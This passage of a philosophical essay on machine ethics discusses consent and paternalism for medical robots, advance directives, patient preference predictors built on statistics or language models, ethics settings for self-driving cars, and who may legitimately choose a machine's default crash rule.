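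Some philosophers would defend Bill's right to board anyway. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false beliefs make a person's decisions less autonomous. But even if boarding is fully Bill's own decision, he would presumably want to know where the train is going.

John Stuart Mill's example of a damaged bridge suggests a better answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to explain soft paternalism, the view that we may interfere only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knows what he is doing. If a man is about to cross the bridge and we can't warn him because he speaks only Japanese, we may hold him back. Once we learn that he knows about the danger, we have to let him go, even if he means to die. A robot on the platform could likewise stand between Bill and the door until he had read the sign,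 then step aside. Dragging him onto another train goes well beyond that. His mistake is also less urgent than a mistake about the bridge, because a trip to Boston doesn't put his life at risk.

### Rejecting paternalism and keeping a default

Leben concludes from Bill's case and others that we must reject paternalism in all its forms, yet he can consistently let a robot operate on a woman who has not consented. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* defines paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty of action for reasons that refer exclusively to her own good. An unconscious woman who has expressed no wishes isn't trying to do anything, so the robot does not interfere with her liberty of action. It treats her because it predicts that she would want treatment.

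Leben overstates his position when he rules out involuntary euthanasia on the ground that any trade-off between one person's goods requires her consent. Surgery on an unconscious patient is such a trade-off, since it injures her now for the sake of her health later. He must mean that consent is required only when the person can give it.

Leben's consistency also depends on the default remaining a prediction of what people want, which has to change when the evidence about their wishes changes. Suppose surveys showed that most people over ninety with a certain illness would not want resuscitation. A designer who still had robots resuscitate them, because she thinks more life is good for them, would be replacing their idea of a good life with her own.

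Conly defends the opposite view in *Against Autonomy*, arguing that people choose irrationally so often that they defeat their own goals, so governments should sometimes stop them. Whatever its merits for public policy, this argument is little use to a machine that relies on a default, because a machine that does not know a person's goals can't tell whether her choice defeats them.

### A refusal before losing consciousness

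In another of Leben's cases, a patient needs a blood transfusion to survive, but says it is against her religion and she would rather die. She then passes out. Dr House, the television doctor, realises he could transfuse her without her knowledge and tell her that prayer had saved her.

A distinction in Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* explains why this is worse than dragging Bill to his train. Bill is wrong by a standard he accepts, since he wants to go to New York, whereas House overrides the patient by a standard wholly external to her values.

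Leben's students are usually split about the case, and Leben takes the patient's side. Elsewhere in the book, he writes that a doctor in an emergency must put saving the patient's life first, even if it is right to respect a religious refusal when there is time. The two passages are consistent only if the emergency exception is limited to patients who have given no answer. This patient answered before she lost consciousness, and losing consciousness did not withdraw her answer.

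Both ideas of consent support her refusal at first. The refusal is excellent evidence, because it is only minutes old, and it is also her decision. The two ideas conflict if the robot predicts that she would have changed her mind. Enoch describes an unconscious Christian Scientist who is sincere in his faith but, if awake, would have given in to the fear of death and asked for blood. Enoch is not sure what a doctor should do.

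The case is easier if the patient has actually refused. Consent is better understood as permission than as evidence of her present preferences, so the robot has to go by the last decision she made. If consent were only evidence, a confident enough prediction that she had changed her mind could justify the transfusion, and refusing would be pointless when it mattered most.

The case is harder when a man refuses treatment because he is afraid of needles and then faints. Enoch thinks the fainting removes the main problem with treating him. But a robot that acted on this view would have to judge which refusals express a patient's real self. Enoch suggests that we may not want the state to make such judgments about its citizens, and a robot manufacturer is no better qualified to make them.

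A simpler solution is for the robot to ask the man, while he is still awake, whether it may go ahead if he faints. Some frightened people would gladly say yes, and that would be actual permission. If there is no time to ask, the robot should respect his refusal. However, this policy could let someone die because of a fear he never wanted to have.

### Risk for someone else's benefit

So far, the machine has been acting for the good of the person it acts on. A car may also have to put one person at risk for the sake of another. Suppose it is about to hit a lorry and can either brake in its lane or swerve towards a man on the pavement:

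| | Passenger's risk of death | Bystander's risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 2% | 0% |
| Swerve | 0.5% | 1% |

Leximin requires the car to swerve, because swerving lowers the largest risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. A rule that minimised total risk would require the same. The bystander gains nothing from the swerve and has not agreed to it, while the passenger at least chose to get into the car. Braking would leave the bystander alone, so the reply that doing nothing also lacks consent does not work here.

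A defender of the rule might say that the person affected would have agreed to it beforehand, since he is sometimes a passenger himself and the rule lowers his overall risk. The lower risk may be a good reason for the rule, but his imagined agreement adds nothing to it, as the second doubt about hypothetical consent suggests. The argument also does not apply to someone who never travels by car.

Enoch's distinction supports the same conclusion. When people's interests conflict, they care strongly about who gets to decide. He remarks that a dictatorship whose policies matched its subjects' deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship. So even if a bystander would have agreed to a rule, that doesn't show that the manufacturer was entitled to choose it for him. Only the rule's fairness to both the bystander and the passenger could justify letting the car swerve. This is another reason to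 limit how much one person may lose for another's sake.

### What the machine owes afterwards

If a robot may treat the unconscious woman because treatment preserves her ability to decide, it must return the decision to her as soon as it can. Suppose that clamping an artery in her leg gives her a 0.90 chance of survival and amputating the leg gives her 0.91. The robot should still use the clamp, because she could choose amputation later, but an amputation can't be undone. If the clamp gave her only a 0.50 chance, the same reasoning would favour amputation, because she would be far more likely to live to make any decisions.

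Once she wakes, the robot should tell her what it did and stop if she objects, much as the emergency research rule requires researchers to do. House's story about prayer would be a harm even on Leben's list, which counts deception as a loss of opportunity. The robot should tell every patient about a transfusion, even if Enoch is right that hiding one from someone afraid of needles is much less of a problem than hiding one from a Christian Scientist. The robot may not know which kind of patient it has treated, and a patient who never hears about the first transfusion has no reason to forbid a second.

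As long as the patient understands her situation, her objection counts even if stopping undoes the benefit of what the robot has already done. If stopping at once would be dangerous, for example when the robot is halfway through closing a wound, it should tell her what would happen if it stopped and ask whether to finish. If she is still too drowsy to follow, it can complete the step that can't wait, but it shouldn't start another.

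Sometimes the patient will be the one in 500 who would have refused the treatment. If the robot looked for her wishes and found nothing, its decision was reasonable, but she has still lost something that mattered to her. Telling her that she would otherwise have died does not answer her objection, because she would have accepted death. The robot's operator should acknowledge that the treatment went against her faith and record her refusal so that she isn't given it again.

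An explanation is not enough for an injured bystander, because it leaves him to bear the harm done to protect someone else. There is a good case for compensating him even if nobody was at fault, and for having the car's insurance pay, since the passenger benefited.

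## Recorded or predicted wishes instead of a standard default

A patient who wakes to learn that a robot gave her a blood transfusion against her faith can object that its default did not take her in particular into account. Designers could try to meet this objection by having the robot act on what she said earlier, or on a prediction of what she would say if asked.

### Best interests and substituted judgment

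People who decide for a patient usually choose either what is good for people in her condition (the best-interests standard) or what she would have chosen (substituted judgment). *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she were able to, and the claim is that others should decide the same way.

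A patient's presumed wishes normally come before her best interests. *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, from the Technical University of Munich, explains that relatives or legal representatives try to establish those wishes, and that doctors go by her best interests if an acute emergency makes this impossible. Relatives do not always follow this order. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent of those deciding for a patient focused more on her well-being than on her preferences.

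Leben's default protects the unconscious woman's life and health, which are good for nearly anyone in her condition. This matches a best-interests standard, but the justification is substituted judgment, because the robot protects them on the grounds that she probably wants them. It has no information about her as an individual. If it then finds evidence that she would refuse treatment, it should not treat her, whereas a robot following best interests might still do so. Better information about her should therefore replace the default, and the practical problem is where a machine could get it.

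### Written instructions

One source of recorded wishes is an advance directive, a person's instructions about treatment for a time when she can't speak for herself. The Ontario Court of Appeal's decision in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) shows how much authority such instructions can have.

In June 1979, Georgette Malette was brought to an Ontario hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash. A nurse found a card in her purse, signed but neither dated nor witnessed, which identified her as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. The emergency doctor, David Shulman, learned of the card but gave her transfusions when her condition worsened, and he continued after her daughter arrived and objected. Malette recovered well and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had treated her competently and might have saved her life, but awarded her $20,000 for battery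 because he had given her blood without her permission. The appeal court upheld the award.

The judges held that Malette's card removed the usual assumption that an emergency patient wants treatment. Shulman argued that she might have left the faith, signed under pressure, not understood the risks, or changed her mind if she had known she was close to death. The judges answered that he had no evidence for any of this. If he had had such evidence, he could have treated her like any other emergency patient.

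This test is especially important for a machine, which can turn a general doubt into a number. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. A robot that counted this figure against every card might override any refusal that put a life at risk, so carrying a card would protect nobody. Under the court's test, the robot would need evidence about this patient or this card to override a refusal. However, an old card may bind someone who has changed her mind and forgotten the card. A care robot could reduce that risk by asking its owner every year whether her instructions still stand.

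The ruling also gives manufacturers a bad incentive. A doctor is not liable if he has no reason to believe that the patient would refuse, so a company might protect itself by building a robot that never checks for a directive. Designers should have the robot check whenever it can do so without dangerous delay, much as the emergency research rule requires researchers to try to reach a patient's representative.

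Often the robot will find no directive that helps. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write one, and that those written often don't cover the situation that arises. Malette's card was effective because it ruled out one well-known procedure in all circumstances. A note asking for "no heroic measures" doesn't settle whether a robot should clamp an artery. It is only evidence of the patient's outlook, and the robot still has to predict from it what she would want.

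### Ethics settings in cars

A car's owner could leave instructions too. In 2015, Jason Millar argued that designers should, within reason, let users make the moral choices a self-driving car carries out. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, describe a control for doing this. Its altruistic setting puts other people's lives first, its egoistic setting puts the passenger's first, and its impartial setting gives both equal weight. If the passenger is in no danger, the setting has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

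Because a car can only estimate the results of a crash, they also propose a continuous dial. The passenger gives her own life a weight of x, which leaves 1 − x for the other person. If swerving would kill her with probability p and going straight on would kill the other person with probability q, the car swerves when

x × p < (1 − x) × q

Suppose a car gives its passenger's life a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's life a weight of 0.4. If swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90 percent chance of killing the pedestrian, the car compares 0.30 (0.6 × 0.5) with 0.36 (0.4 × 0.9) and swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 percent, the second figure would be 0.28 and the car would go straight, although a car that weighted both lives equally would swerve. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the car would hit a pedestrian who was certain to die from the impact,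 to spare its passenger a 10 percent risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. They also expect selfish settings to raise the passenger's insurance premium.

"The Ethical Knob" proposes letting a passenger set in advance how her car weighs her life against other people's, partly for legal reasons. A human driver who saves herself at someone else's expense can sometimes plead necessity, and the paper suggests that a passenger who chose her car's setting might be able to as well. A programmer would find this harder because he was never in danger. But the passenger wasn't in danger either when she chose the setting, so her excuse seems weaker than the driver's.

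Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that individual settings would most likely lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person chooses what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. They therefore favour one mandatory setting. The table shows the problem for two drivers, Ruth and Tom, using invented figures for their annual risks of death per million. A selfish setting lowers the driver's own risk by 1 and raises the other driver's by 3.

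| | Tom chooses impartial | Tom chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth chooses impartial | Ruth 10, Tom 10 | Ruth 13, Tom 9 |
| Ruth chooses selfish | Ruth 9, Tom 13 | Ruth 12, Tom 12 |

Whatever Tom does, Ruth is safer with the selfish setting, and the same is true for him. So they both choose it and face a risk of 12, when they could have faced 10.

The figures are invented, but a selfish setting will normally add more risk for others than it removes for the driver. When one life is at stake on each side, an impartial car takes the path with the lowest total risk, so a selfish car differs from it only when it takes a path with a higher total. In the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, a car that averaged everyone's risk also made others safer, with a fairly small increase in its own risk.

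In surveys from 2015 summarised by Contissa and colleagues, participants approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers, and most seemed to oppose a law imposing the first kind. Contissa and colleagues worry that a mandatory impartial setting would put people off self-driving cars. Suppose the average risk is 10 per million if everyone uses the impartial setting, 12 if everyone uses a selfish one, and 20 for people who drive themselves. If the mandatory setting led more than a fifth of people to keep driving, the average risk would exceed 12, and letting everyone be selfish would have been safer. That is a reason to find out how many people would refuse a car with the mandatory setting.

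The dilemma also depends on people facing similar risks from one another's cars. Someone who drives everywhere might do best if every car were set to put its own occupants first, provided the harm fell mainly on pedestrians. A pedestrian who never uses a car has no dial to set, so the case for protecting her has to be based on fairness.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings and argues for having none. But as Leben points out, a car that steers to avoid collisions has to rank them even if it has no ethics setting.

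A machine should follow a person's recorded wishes about risks that she bears herself. Malette's card refusing blood recorded such a wish, because it limited what others could do to her own body. A selfish dial also records a wish, but it makes the car put someone else in danger. A passenger can accept extra danger to herself to protect a pedestrian, but she can't accept it on behalf of a child in the back seat. She should not decide alone how a car trades one person's risk against another's, and some argue that only the law can settle it.

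### How often relatives are right

When a patient has left no instructions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who decides for her. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report on their 2006 review of 16 studies, in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a total of 151 hypothetical situations. Over 90 percent of the situations involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin.

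Talking about treatment beforehand didn't seem to help either, though the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found a median accuracy of 71 percent, with a range from 33 to 100, and includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences did considerably better. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such discussions seem mainly to make relatives less likely to say they don't know.

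Surrogates can predict most patients' wishes correctly and still miss most of the patients who disagree with the majority. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and surrogates guessed their answers. The surrogates were right in 96 percent of cases, but they identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Because the other 195 patients wanted the drug, always guessing yes would have been right in 97.5 percent of cases, without any knowledge of the individual patients.

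Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule for predicting whether a patient wants life-saving treatment. The rule predicts that she does if she has at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise that she does not. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 percent. They think these scenarios were easier than the rest, which would explain why surrogates did better than their usual 68 percent.

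The rule uses only the patient's prognosis, so a robot could adopt it as a standard default. It should predict wishes better than a default that maximises survival, because 75 percent of 1,311 adults in one national survey would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Leben can accept this change, since his list already includes understanding and the ability to have preferences.

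In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would ask many people about hypothetical treatments and record traits such as their age, education and religion. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with certain traits would want.

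*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to test three machine-learning models that predict whether someone would want resuscitation. One model used demographic facts, another used the kind of information found in health records, and the third added details of personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the person's partner, with the best reaching 70.6 percent. A robot that followed the best model would still get about three people in ten wrong.

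### Predictors built around one person

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing group statistics with a language model trained further on material about the individual patient, such as her emails, health records and questionnaire answers. An update, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), reports that the team is still working on a full prototype. Other researchers have tested simpler versions of the idea.

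In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people aged 40 and over to describe their values to an agent built on the language model GPT-4o. Participants then decided whether they would want resuscitation in each of five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and saw the agent's recommendation after each decision. They accepted 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7 percent). NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* cites that figure when describing a similar system under development in Singapore.

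The acceptance rate overstates how well the agent predicted choices. Nine of the accepted recommendations contradicted what the participant had just chosen, so the agent had predicted only 56 of the 75 choices, or 75 percent. Always giving the most common answer to each situation would have matched 53. This comparison slightly favors the simple rule, because the most common answers come from the same 15 people, but the agent's advantage is still only three choices.

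Larger tests also give modest results. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, created 50 artificial patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. They gave 28 of each patient's choices between two treatments to GPT-4, which predicted 20 more with 70.5 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* describes earlier results of about 70 percent as coming from patients with similar preferences, so those results don't show whether a model can identify patients with unusual preferences, whom the standard default already fails.

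The difficulty may lie partly in how people use language models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that showing models 20 of a person's earlier decisions about who should receive a kidney barely improved their predictions of that person's next ones. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82 percent of the time. So a person's decisions can contain enough information to predict later ones, even when a general-purpose model doesn't use it. These decisions concerned other people's treatment, though, and people may be less consistent about their own.

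### Thin data, group averages and missing reasons

Few patients will have left a record of 20 relevant decisions for a robot to use. In Cheng's experiment, GPT-4's accuracy was 64 percent with ten sample choices and fell to 53 percent, barely better than chance, with only five. Most people's emails contain nothing about resuscitation, and critics of the personalised predictor add that social media posts show the life people want others to see.

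*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents this as a dilemma. If there is relevant evidence of what the patient wanted, people can consult it without a predictor, and if there is none, the predictor has nothing personal to work with. But evidence can be too scattered for people to review in time. A daughter might need weeks to read twenty years of her mother's letters, while a care robot may have only minutes to decide. Six of Sim's 15 participants couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them, so there may also be no one to ask. The dilemma does still apply to a robot that meets a stranger, such as a rescue robot in a flooded building.

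Without evidence about the individual patient, a predictor relies on the groups the patient belongs to. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. They would count a finding that 90 percent of similar men would refuse antibiotics as strong evidence that he would too. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that decisions about a patient should reflect his own values, not correlations with traits such as race or age.

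This objection does not favour the standard default, which also infers what one person wants from what others want, but uses a larger group. The more serious worry is who the mistakes harm. The tenth man in the example would go without antibiotics because of what other Native Americans prefer, while a white patient who wanted the same drug might get it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported using predictors, but concerns included bias against minorities and hospitals using predictions to deny expensive care.

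Group membership can still be a good reason to look for more evidence of what a person wants. Suppose Malette had carried no card, but a robot found that she belonged to a congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses. The robot should try other fluids first, delay the transfusion as long as it safely could, and call her daughter. It should not let her die on that evidence alone, because she might have been one of the members who would accept blood.

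Other critics object that a predictor can't understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether a patient wants treatment can be useful even if nobody understands why. They add that a model could offer reasons for people to check, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate. This is a good answer if the email exists and someone reads it, because a language model can also invent a convincing reason that the patient never had.

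Even a correct prediction with the right reasons is only hypothetical consent, not the patient's permission. A predicted refusal should therefore never have the same authority as Malette's card, and a predicted acceptance should never override such a card.

Researchers cannot fully check these predictions either. They usually compare the predictions with what healthy or conscious people say about imagined situations. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* points out that preferences can change radically with illness, and that patients who recover judge their treatment with hindsight. The same problem affects relatives' guesses and the standard default, so it is a reason for caution about all three.

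### When a less accurate predictor does less harm

Suppose 1,000 unconscious patients need a treatment that 900 of them would want. A robot that always treats is wrong about 100 patients. A predictor that is right about 85 percent of both those who would accept and those who would refuse is wrong about 150. The last row of the table assumes that this predictor gives a near-certain probability of refusal for 40 patients, 38 of whom would refuse.

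| Policy | Treated against their wishes | Denied treatment they wanted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Follow the predictor | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Withhold only when a refusal is nearly certain | 62 | 2 | 64 |

If both kinds of error do equal harm, always treating is better than following the predictor every time. But let T be the harm of treating someone who would have refused, and W the harm of withholding treatment from someone who wanted it. Following the predictor prevents 85 unwanted treatments and wrongly withholds 135 wanted ones, so it does less harm than always treating when

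85 × T > 135 × W

or when an unwanted treatment is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a missed one.

For most patients who need blood after a crash, this is false, because someone who wanted to live would die without the treatment. It could be true of resuscitation in the last weeks of a terminal illness. A patient who wanted resuscitation might gain only a few days, while one who didn't might spend her last days on a ventilator with broken ribs. Probably fewer than 90 percent of such patients would want it, which would favour the predictor further.

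A robot should use the predictor's probability instead of a plain yes or no. If r is the chance that the patient would refuse, the robot should withhold treatment only when

r × T > (1 − r) × W

If a missed treatment is four times as bad as an unwanted one, the robot should withhold treatment only when r is above 0.8. Without individual information, r is 0.1 in this example, so the robot treats everyone, as it would under the standard default. In the table, the predictor expects 220 patients to refuse (85 correctly and 135 wrongly), so a predicted refusal with no confidence level attached raises r to only about 0.39. Only the predictor's most confident predictions should change what the robot does, and designers must first check that its confidence levels match how often it is right.

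In Sim's workshops, 13 of the agent's 19 wrong predictions would have led to resuscitating someone who had refused, and the other six would have withheld resuscitation from someone who wanted it. The agent's 75 percent accuracy does not show this difference, which a designer would need to know when choosing between the agent and a default. Researchers should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

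A predictor may be more useful before an emergency. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that it could draft an advance directive for a person to correct and approve while she is still able to. Her approval would make the directive her own decision, and the robot could then follow it as it would Malette's card. But Sim's participants accepted nine recommendations that went against their own earlier choices, which suggests that people may come to accept whatever the predictor recommends. The robot should record a person's own answer before showing her the draft. If she then changes her answer, the robot should ask again on another day before treating the new one as final.

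## Who may choose the default

A robot that follows recorded wishes and uses predictions carefully will still meet strangers it has no information about. It then uses a default that somebody chose, usually at the company that built it. In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver-assistance systems at Mercedes-Benz, told reporters at a Paris motor show that if a self-driving car could be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". According to Leben, the *Daily Mail* soon reported that the company's cars would run over a child. He thinks any answer would have produced a terrible headline.

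Many people think von Hugo's answer was wrong. But a pedestrian could also object that it was not his answer to give, and she could say this even if he had picked the best possible rule. Her objection is about legitimacy:

1. A default settles how a machine treats people's weightiest interests, such as their lives, when they cannot speak for themselves.
2. Someone may hold that kind of power over others only if they have authorised it, or if he can justify his use of it in terms that each of them can accept.
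3. A machine's designers have neither their authorisation nor such a justification.
4. The designers therefore have no right to choose the default.

A crash rule works more like a law than a price does, so a company may need some right to set one, just as even a wise ruler needs some right to rule. That need is less obvious when a company opens a factory or raises a price, although these decisions also affect strangers. The German research institute bidt points out that human drivers react by instinct and affect only the people around them, whereas a company works out a car's decisions in advance and similar programming can spread across many vehicles. Suppose two million cars run the same software, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of having to choose between two people. One decision at the company then determines the outcome of about 20 such cases a year, as well as how much room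 the cars leave when they overtake a cyclist.

### Whether designers can calculate the answer

Leben compares solving moral problems to building a bridge, and would reply that designers can justify a default by showing that it solves the problem. He says that if moral questions had no objective answers, each group would lobby for its own intuitions, and a robot built from the resulting mixture would resemble Plato's "democratic man", whom competing interests push back and forth.

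Leben also imagines a robot on a nineteenth-century American plantation. The owner would have seen a robot that freed his slaves as a villain, and the laws of most southern states would have supported him. Leben concludes that a robot may sometimes have to be morally better than the people around it.

The example shows that the law can be terribly wrong, but not that designers may decide alone. The enslaved people had no part in making those laws, and nobody could have justified the laws to them, so the laws fail the objection's test as badly as any laws could. Someone who cares about legitimacy can condemn the laws for that reason.

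The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that designers should look for principles that people with different values can accept as fair. Even if a designer had found the true moral theory, he argued, she could not prove it to everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about what matters. Building her theory into a powerful machine would therefore impose it on people who reject it.

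The history of Leben's own rule supports Gabriel. Leben improved the way it breaks ties, but if a manufacturer had already installed the earlier version, an update would have changed who died in some crashes because one philosopher had revised his view. Bridge builders also revise their methods, but they can test a new method by whether bridges stand or fall. Leben had no such test to show that his earlier rule was wrong.

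One difficulty with Gabriel's position is that a fair process can still endorse something dreadful. He recognises this and warns against tying machines too closely to present-day morality. He suggests, among other things, starting from human rights, which people support for different reasons. Some believe life is sacred, for example, while others see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state. But he notes that the most widely supported rights are rights against harm, and that they do not give guidance in every situation. For example, they would forbid a care robot from assaulting its owner but would not settle which of two pedestrians a skidding car should hit.

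### What a poll leaves to the designers

An obvious remedy is to ask people what they want and build that. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, considers why designers might do this. It seems fair to give people a say in decisions that affect them, some designers would rather not make the ethical decisions themselves, and a group may judge better than one person. That last claim requires a standard of "better" that does not itself come from the group.

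Baum's main point is that the decision stays with designers even when they use a poll. Before a machine can learn what society thinks, designers have to decide whom to count, how to find out people's views and how to combine them. They cannot leave these questions to the poll, because its result depends on the answers. He compares this with votes about who may vote. Women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

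A car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives no say to anyone else. Seth Baum cites a study in which the energy that self-driving cars used per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how they were programmed. Occupants may prefer a faster style that wastes energy, while other people breathe the resulting pollution. A poll of adults would also leave out children under 15, who are about a quarter of the world's people and are affected by how cars drive too.

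In the surveys described earlier, people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. A designer who asks people what cars should do will therefore get a different default from one who asks which car they would buy.

**How to combine them.** Suppose three equally large groups rank three crash rules:

| Group | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
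| A | Protect passengers | Save the most lives | Protect the worst-placed person |
| B | Save the most lives | Protect the worst-placed person | Protect passengers |
| C | Protect the worst-placed person | Protect passengers | Save the most lives |

Groups A and C prefer protecting passengers to saving the most lives. Groups A and B prefer saving the most lives to protecting the worst-placed person. Groups B and C prefer protecting the worst-placed person to protecting passengers. Whichever rule the designer picks, two thirds of the public would prefer the same alternative. If she holds a vote between two rules and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so she can choose the result by choosing the order.

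In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet studied how majority preferences can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, every method of combining people's rankings violates at least one of a few modest conditions. A designer can avoid the cycle by awarding points for each place in the ranking, but then she has to decide how many points each place is worth.

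Baum and Slavkovik (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They argue that combining people's opinions cannot replace the moral work of weighing considerations against each other, and only moves that work elsewhere, often where nobody can see it.

Polling can still be useful despite these three problems. Elections have them too, and few people conclude that elections confer no authority. But public law sets the rules of an election, and the losers can campaign to change them, whereas a company that runs a survey writes the rules itself. A survey therefore cannot authorise a default unless someone other than the company has authorised how it was run.

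Polling also gives people a reason to manipulate public opinion. Seth Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could try to bias a machine that follows society's values by changing those values or by changing who belongs to society. Fertility policy and genocide are extreme examples of the latter. A milder example would be a carmaker that runs advertisements about protecting your family for a year before sending out the questionnaire.

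### What separates a default from an airbag

Another reply is that every product has settings that somebody chose without a public vote. The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) applied the same principle to collision-avoidance systems as to airbags and seat belts. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect of it to minimise the risk.

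The comparison with airbags is helpful for faulty software but less so for a default crash rule. An airbag that inflates improperly has malfunctioned, but a car that steers into a pedestrian because of its crash rule is working as its designers intended. A crash rule can also move danger from a passenger to someone who gains nothing from the car, whereas an airbag mostly endangers the people it protects.

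The original American airbag standard in effect put one group's safety ahead of another's without anybody announcing it. It required airbags to protect an average-sized man who was not wearing a seat belt, so they inflated with great force, and they killed some children and small adults. But a public agency had set the standard and could change it when the deaths came to light, and it later allowed weaker airbags. The case therefore supports public rules more than it supports leaving defaults to manufacturers.

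A manufacturer might still say that it can justify its default to everyone, because its cars are safer than human drivers. The table uses invented figures for the annual risk of death per million people.

| | Someone who drives everywhere | Someone who only walks |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 40 | 20 |
| Self-driving cars that put passengers first | 8 | 10 |
| Self-driving cars that count everyone equally | 10 | 6 |

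Both kinds of self-driving car make the driver and the walker safer, so both people have a good reason to accept them. But the driver is safer with one default and the walker with the other. The manufacturer's safety record justifies selling the car, but it does not justify exposing the walker to a risk of 10 when the other default would have exposed her to a risk of 6.

The problem is smaller for a care robot whose owner chose it and can change its settings. The need for public authority grows with the risk a machine imposes on people who never agreed to have it near them.

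The objection also goes too far if it forbids designers to choose any rule until the public decides. A car that steers away from collisions has to rank them, so a ban on ranking would keep out cars that make everyone safer. It is more reasonable to let designers choose provisionally, much as a passer-by may bandage a stranger until an ambulance arrives. They should then publish the rule and give way when someone with a better claim to decide does so.

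### Possible sources of authority

One candidate for that better claim is public reason, the practice of justifying shared rules only by arguments that people of different faiths and philosophies could accept. Brändle and Schmidt think it can settle the default for cars by starting from moral beliefs that citizens already share. Under this test, a carmaker could not defend leximin by saying that morality evolved to make selfish creatures cooperate, because many citizens reject that theory. It could instead argue that nobody should face a large risk for someone else's small convenience. But several crash rules may pass the test, and someone would still have to choose among them.

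Surveys can at least show what people would find hard to accept. In the largest, the Moral Machine experiment (Awad et al., 2018), more than two million people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. The characters included children, old people, doctors and homeless people. Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

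The strength of these preferences varied across three broad clusters of countries, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which included many Latin American countries. If a survey had the authority to set the default, the priority a car gives to older people might have to change when it crosses a border.

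The participants were also volunteers who found the website, so they did not represent their countries. Most of their choices were between certain deaths, while a real car compares risks. Even if a perfect survey showed that most people would give an old man less protection, that would not give him a reason to accept it.

Citizen panels avoid some of these faults. Organisers choose a small group by lot, give its members evidence and time to discuss it, and ask for recommendations. A panel could consider how a rule distributes risk over a lifetime, which is the question that matters most for cars, and it could include people who never drive. But the rest of the public did not choose the panel, so an elected body needs to adopt its advice. Experts appointed by the European Commission took a similar view in 2020, when they declined to prescribe solutions for every dilemma and said the public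 should help to work them out.

Legislation has the strongest claim of the four. Voters can remove legislators, courts can review what they pass, and a statute binds every manufacturer. But children and foreign visitors cannot vote, and a statute has no authority beyond the border. Legislators can also avoid the hardest part of the question, as Germany's did.

### Germany's ethics commission

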